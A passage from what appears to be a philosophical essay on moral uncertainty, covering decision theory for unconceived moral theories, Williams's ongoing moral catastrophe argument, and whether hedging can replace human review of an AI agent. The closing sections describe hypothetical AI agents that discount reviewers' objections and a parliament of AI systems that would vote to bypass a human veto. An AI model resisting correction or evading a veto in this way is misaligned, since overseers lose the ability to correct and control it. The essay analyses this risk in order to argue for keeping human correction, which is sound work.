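Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, propose a way to estimate this. They consider decisions such as whether to have a child. The philosopher Laurie Paul had argued that nobody can make such a choice rationally, because only the experience reveals what it is like. Steele and Stefánsson treat the experience as awareness growth, in which a person becomes aware of possibilities they hadn't considered. A new parent might discover a kind of tiredness they didn't know existed, or realise that a child's sociability matters to them.

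They add a column headed "??" to the usual decision table, for whatever the person has failed to think of. To fill it in, the person should ask how someone exactly like them, but aware of more, would value each outcome. They won't know for certain, so they take an average over the possibilities. In symbols, the present value of option f in the unknown case is

v(f(??)) = Σᵢ P(vᵢ⁺) × vᵢ⁺(f(??))

where each vᵢ⁺ is a set of values the person might have once they know more. This simple form assumes that the growth in awareness changes nothing else about the person, and that it is not expected to change how probable they think the unknown case is.

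The probabilities can come from experience. Steele and Stefánsson cite the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who suggest that when people intervene in the environment, surprises are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson would look at narrower classes of decision, such as a change of career, where the unexpected is sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad. Except as a last resort, they reject the idea that the "??" column should just measure how much a person enjoys surprises.

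For Alice, the relevant experience would be past discoveries in ethics. Suppose she judges, with invented numbers, that nine in ten newly discovered theories would put b 5 points ahead of c, and that one in ten would put c 24 points ahead. On average b is ahead by 2.1. That average is all she needs to choose between b and c herself. But if she puts only the average in the column, the catch-all becomes one more theory that ranks b above c, and no reserve would justify asking the reviewer. She has to keep the possibilities separate, because the value of correction depends on the cases where c is better. The reviewer would leave b alone in nine cases and gain 24 points in the tenth, for an average gain of 2.4, so asking beats simply doing b once the reserve exceeds about 4.2%.

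The method is harder to apply to moral theories than to parenthood. The formula requires present and future values to share a scale, and it is already unclear how to compare T1 with T2, let alone with a theory nobody has described. Steele and Stefánsson also say that people should defer only to future selves who are more enlightened. A prospective parent can talk to parents, but judging which moral views are more enlightened seems to require already having a moral view. Their approach does at least require Alice to state what she expects from an unlisted theory, which is better than leaving the column out and so treating it as empty.

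Other work on unconceived possibilities focuses on probabilities. In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) imagine a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She expects 1% of dishes to be infected if the kitchen is careful and 20% if it is careless. All five test positive, which multiplies the odds that the kitchen is careless rather than careful by more than three million. Only then does it occur to her that her test strips may be contaminated, a hypothesis that had a probability of zero under standard Bayesianism.

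Wenmackers and Romeijn give the catch-all an unspecified probability above zero and no definite likelihood. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, it takes its probability from the catch-all, and the old hypotheses keep their odds relative to one another. If Alice hears of T3 and gives it 10%, T1 and T2 drop to 54% and 36%. The expected scores of a, b and c become 5.4, 4.3 and 2.2, and she switches to a.

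Before that day, she can't decide from the scheme alone whether to ask the reviewer. The answer depends on whether her reserve is above 0.4%, and Wenmackers and Romeijn decline to give the reserve a value. That is honest, but an agent still has to act as if it were either above or below 0.4%.

*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the scheme also loses the usual guarantee that an agent's predictions will come to match those of the true hypothesis, and offers a modified version that keeps a form of the guarantee. The guarantee can fail when people keep proposing false hypotheses fitted to old data. Moral philosophers often design theories to fit judgements they have already made, so the danger seems real here too. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends the orthodox view, arguing that ordinary Bayesianism, including its catch-all hypothesis, can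 accommodate new possibilities. This dispute is about probabilities, so Alice would still need scores whichever side is right.

### Unknown moral catastrophes and keeping options open

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two reasons to think that 0.4% is a modest amount to reserve for a theory nobody has thought of. The first is that nearly every past society did terrible things that many of its members sincerely thought were right. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, yet they crucified people and kept slaves. Given this history, it would be odd if ours were the first generation to have got everything right.

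His other reason is arithmetical. Suppose we are 95% confident, on each of 15 issues, that our society isn't making a catastrophic mistake. If the issues are independent, the chance that we are right about all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Williams thinks the real figure is lower, partly because some possible mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently. If all 15 mistakes excluded one another, the chance of having made none would be only 25%. But moral errors may have a common source, such as a failure to care about outsiders. If we must be making either all 15 mistakes or none, the chance of having made none is 95%.

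People already argue about most of the mistakes on Williams's list, such as abortion, prisons and world poverty, so a hedging agent could include theories that condemn each of them. His example of a real blind spot is the possibility that the human brain contains two minds, one of which takes orders from the other. If so, there would be 300 million slaves in America whom nobody had noticed. His argument makes it likely that something is badly wrong somewhere, but it doesn't establish how likely an unlisted theory is to matter in any one decision. Alice needs that second probability, and 0.4% is not an unreasonably high estimate of it.

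Williams doubts that hedging against particular risks is enough. On many issues, a society could make a catastrophic error in either direction. For example, a country may be fighting too many wars, or too few to rescue people from tyrants. Precautions against one error use up resources needed to guard against another, and nobody can hedge in this way against an issue that nobody has considered. Williams also rejects doing as little as possible, because we may have duties to help and because an inactive society learns little.

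Williams recommends that societies try to find their mistakes faster and make themselves easier to change. They should save money for moral emergencies, as they stockpile supplies for military ones, and avoid laws that bind their successors. In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery, but the states didn't ratify it. Williams prefers sunset clauses, under which a policy lapses unless people who have lived with it choose to renew it.

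Suppose Alice can give up 0.1 in value to do b in a way that lets her switch to c if somebody states T3 in time, and the chance that somebody does is one half. The expected benefit is 12ε, so the flexibility is worth the loss if her reserve, ε, is above about 0.8%. She doesn't need to know what T3 is, but she does need to know that somebody might work it out and have a rough idea of how much would be at stake.

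Without a reserve, she won't pay to keep b reversible, because T1 and T2 both score the cheaper, irreversible version 0.1 higher. She would pay to keep a available if she expected to learn more about whether T1 or T2 was right, but neither theory gives her a reason to keep c. An agent that hedges over a fixed list can therefore look quite cautious while discarding the options that are best only under an unlisted theory.

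Williams concedes that his measures are means to an end and that some might need to be reversed. He is willing to consider less privacy and more austere lives if these would speed up moral progress. A society that took such steps to address a catastrophe it had not identified could easily cause a recognizable one.

### Hedging as a substitute for human correction

There is a case for giving an agent a good list of moral theories and a sensible rule for weighing them, and then doing without human oversight. Hedging works on every decision, however small or urgent, whereas each human review loses 0.1, which adds up over many decisions. Hedging also guards against a dogmatic reviewer, since someone convinced of T1 would replace b with a, which loses 7 if T2 is right. And review adds nothing if the reviewer has the same blind spot as the list, as a Roman reviewer would have had about most of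 the Roman practices we now find appalling.

These are strong reasons to hedge, but weaker reasons to hedge instead of accepting correction, because the two protect against different errors. Hedging limits the damage if the truth is one of the listed theories or a mixture of them. A reviewer can help when it is neither, provided the reviewer notices something the list leaves out. Reviewers will often fail to notice, but the hedging agent is certain to miss it and will do b every time it faces the same choice.

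The agent also has trouble recognising when it needs help. If a reviewer objects to b and wants c, T1 and T2 both imply that the objection is a mistake, so the agent has no more reason to do c than Carey's faulty agent had to follow its orders. Reserving some probability for unlisted theories would let the agent treat the objection as evidence for them, but only if the designer has also specified that people are more likely to object when an unlisted theory is true.

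Dale and Saad propose combining the two methods in a parliament of AI systems with deliberately different outlooks, perhaps a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The parliament could act only when its members largely agreed, and people might also have a veto. They reason that an argument that misleads one member is unlikely to mislead them all, so the parliament's mistakes will mostly be failures to act, which people can correct later. They acknowledge that this is less attractive where hesitation is dangerous, as in highway driving.

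Requiring agreement works well when the members have different blind spots, but it can fail when they share one. Suppose that c in Alice's example is doing nothing, and that a parliament of only T1 and T2 supporters needs consensus to act. The T2 members block a because they score it below doing nothing. Nobody blocks b, which everyone scores 5 points above doing nothing. If T3 is true, the parliament has rejected a, which would have scored 0, and approved b, which scores −20.

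The human veto is then the only safeguard left, and the members have no reason to value it, because they score the result 5 points worse each time someone uses it to stop b. They would all vote to bypass it if they could do so with little loss. The designer would have to put the veto beyond their reach, or give them a reason to respect it that doesn't depend on the theories they represent.
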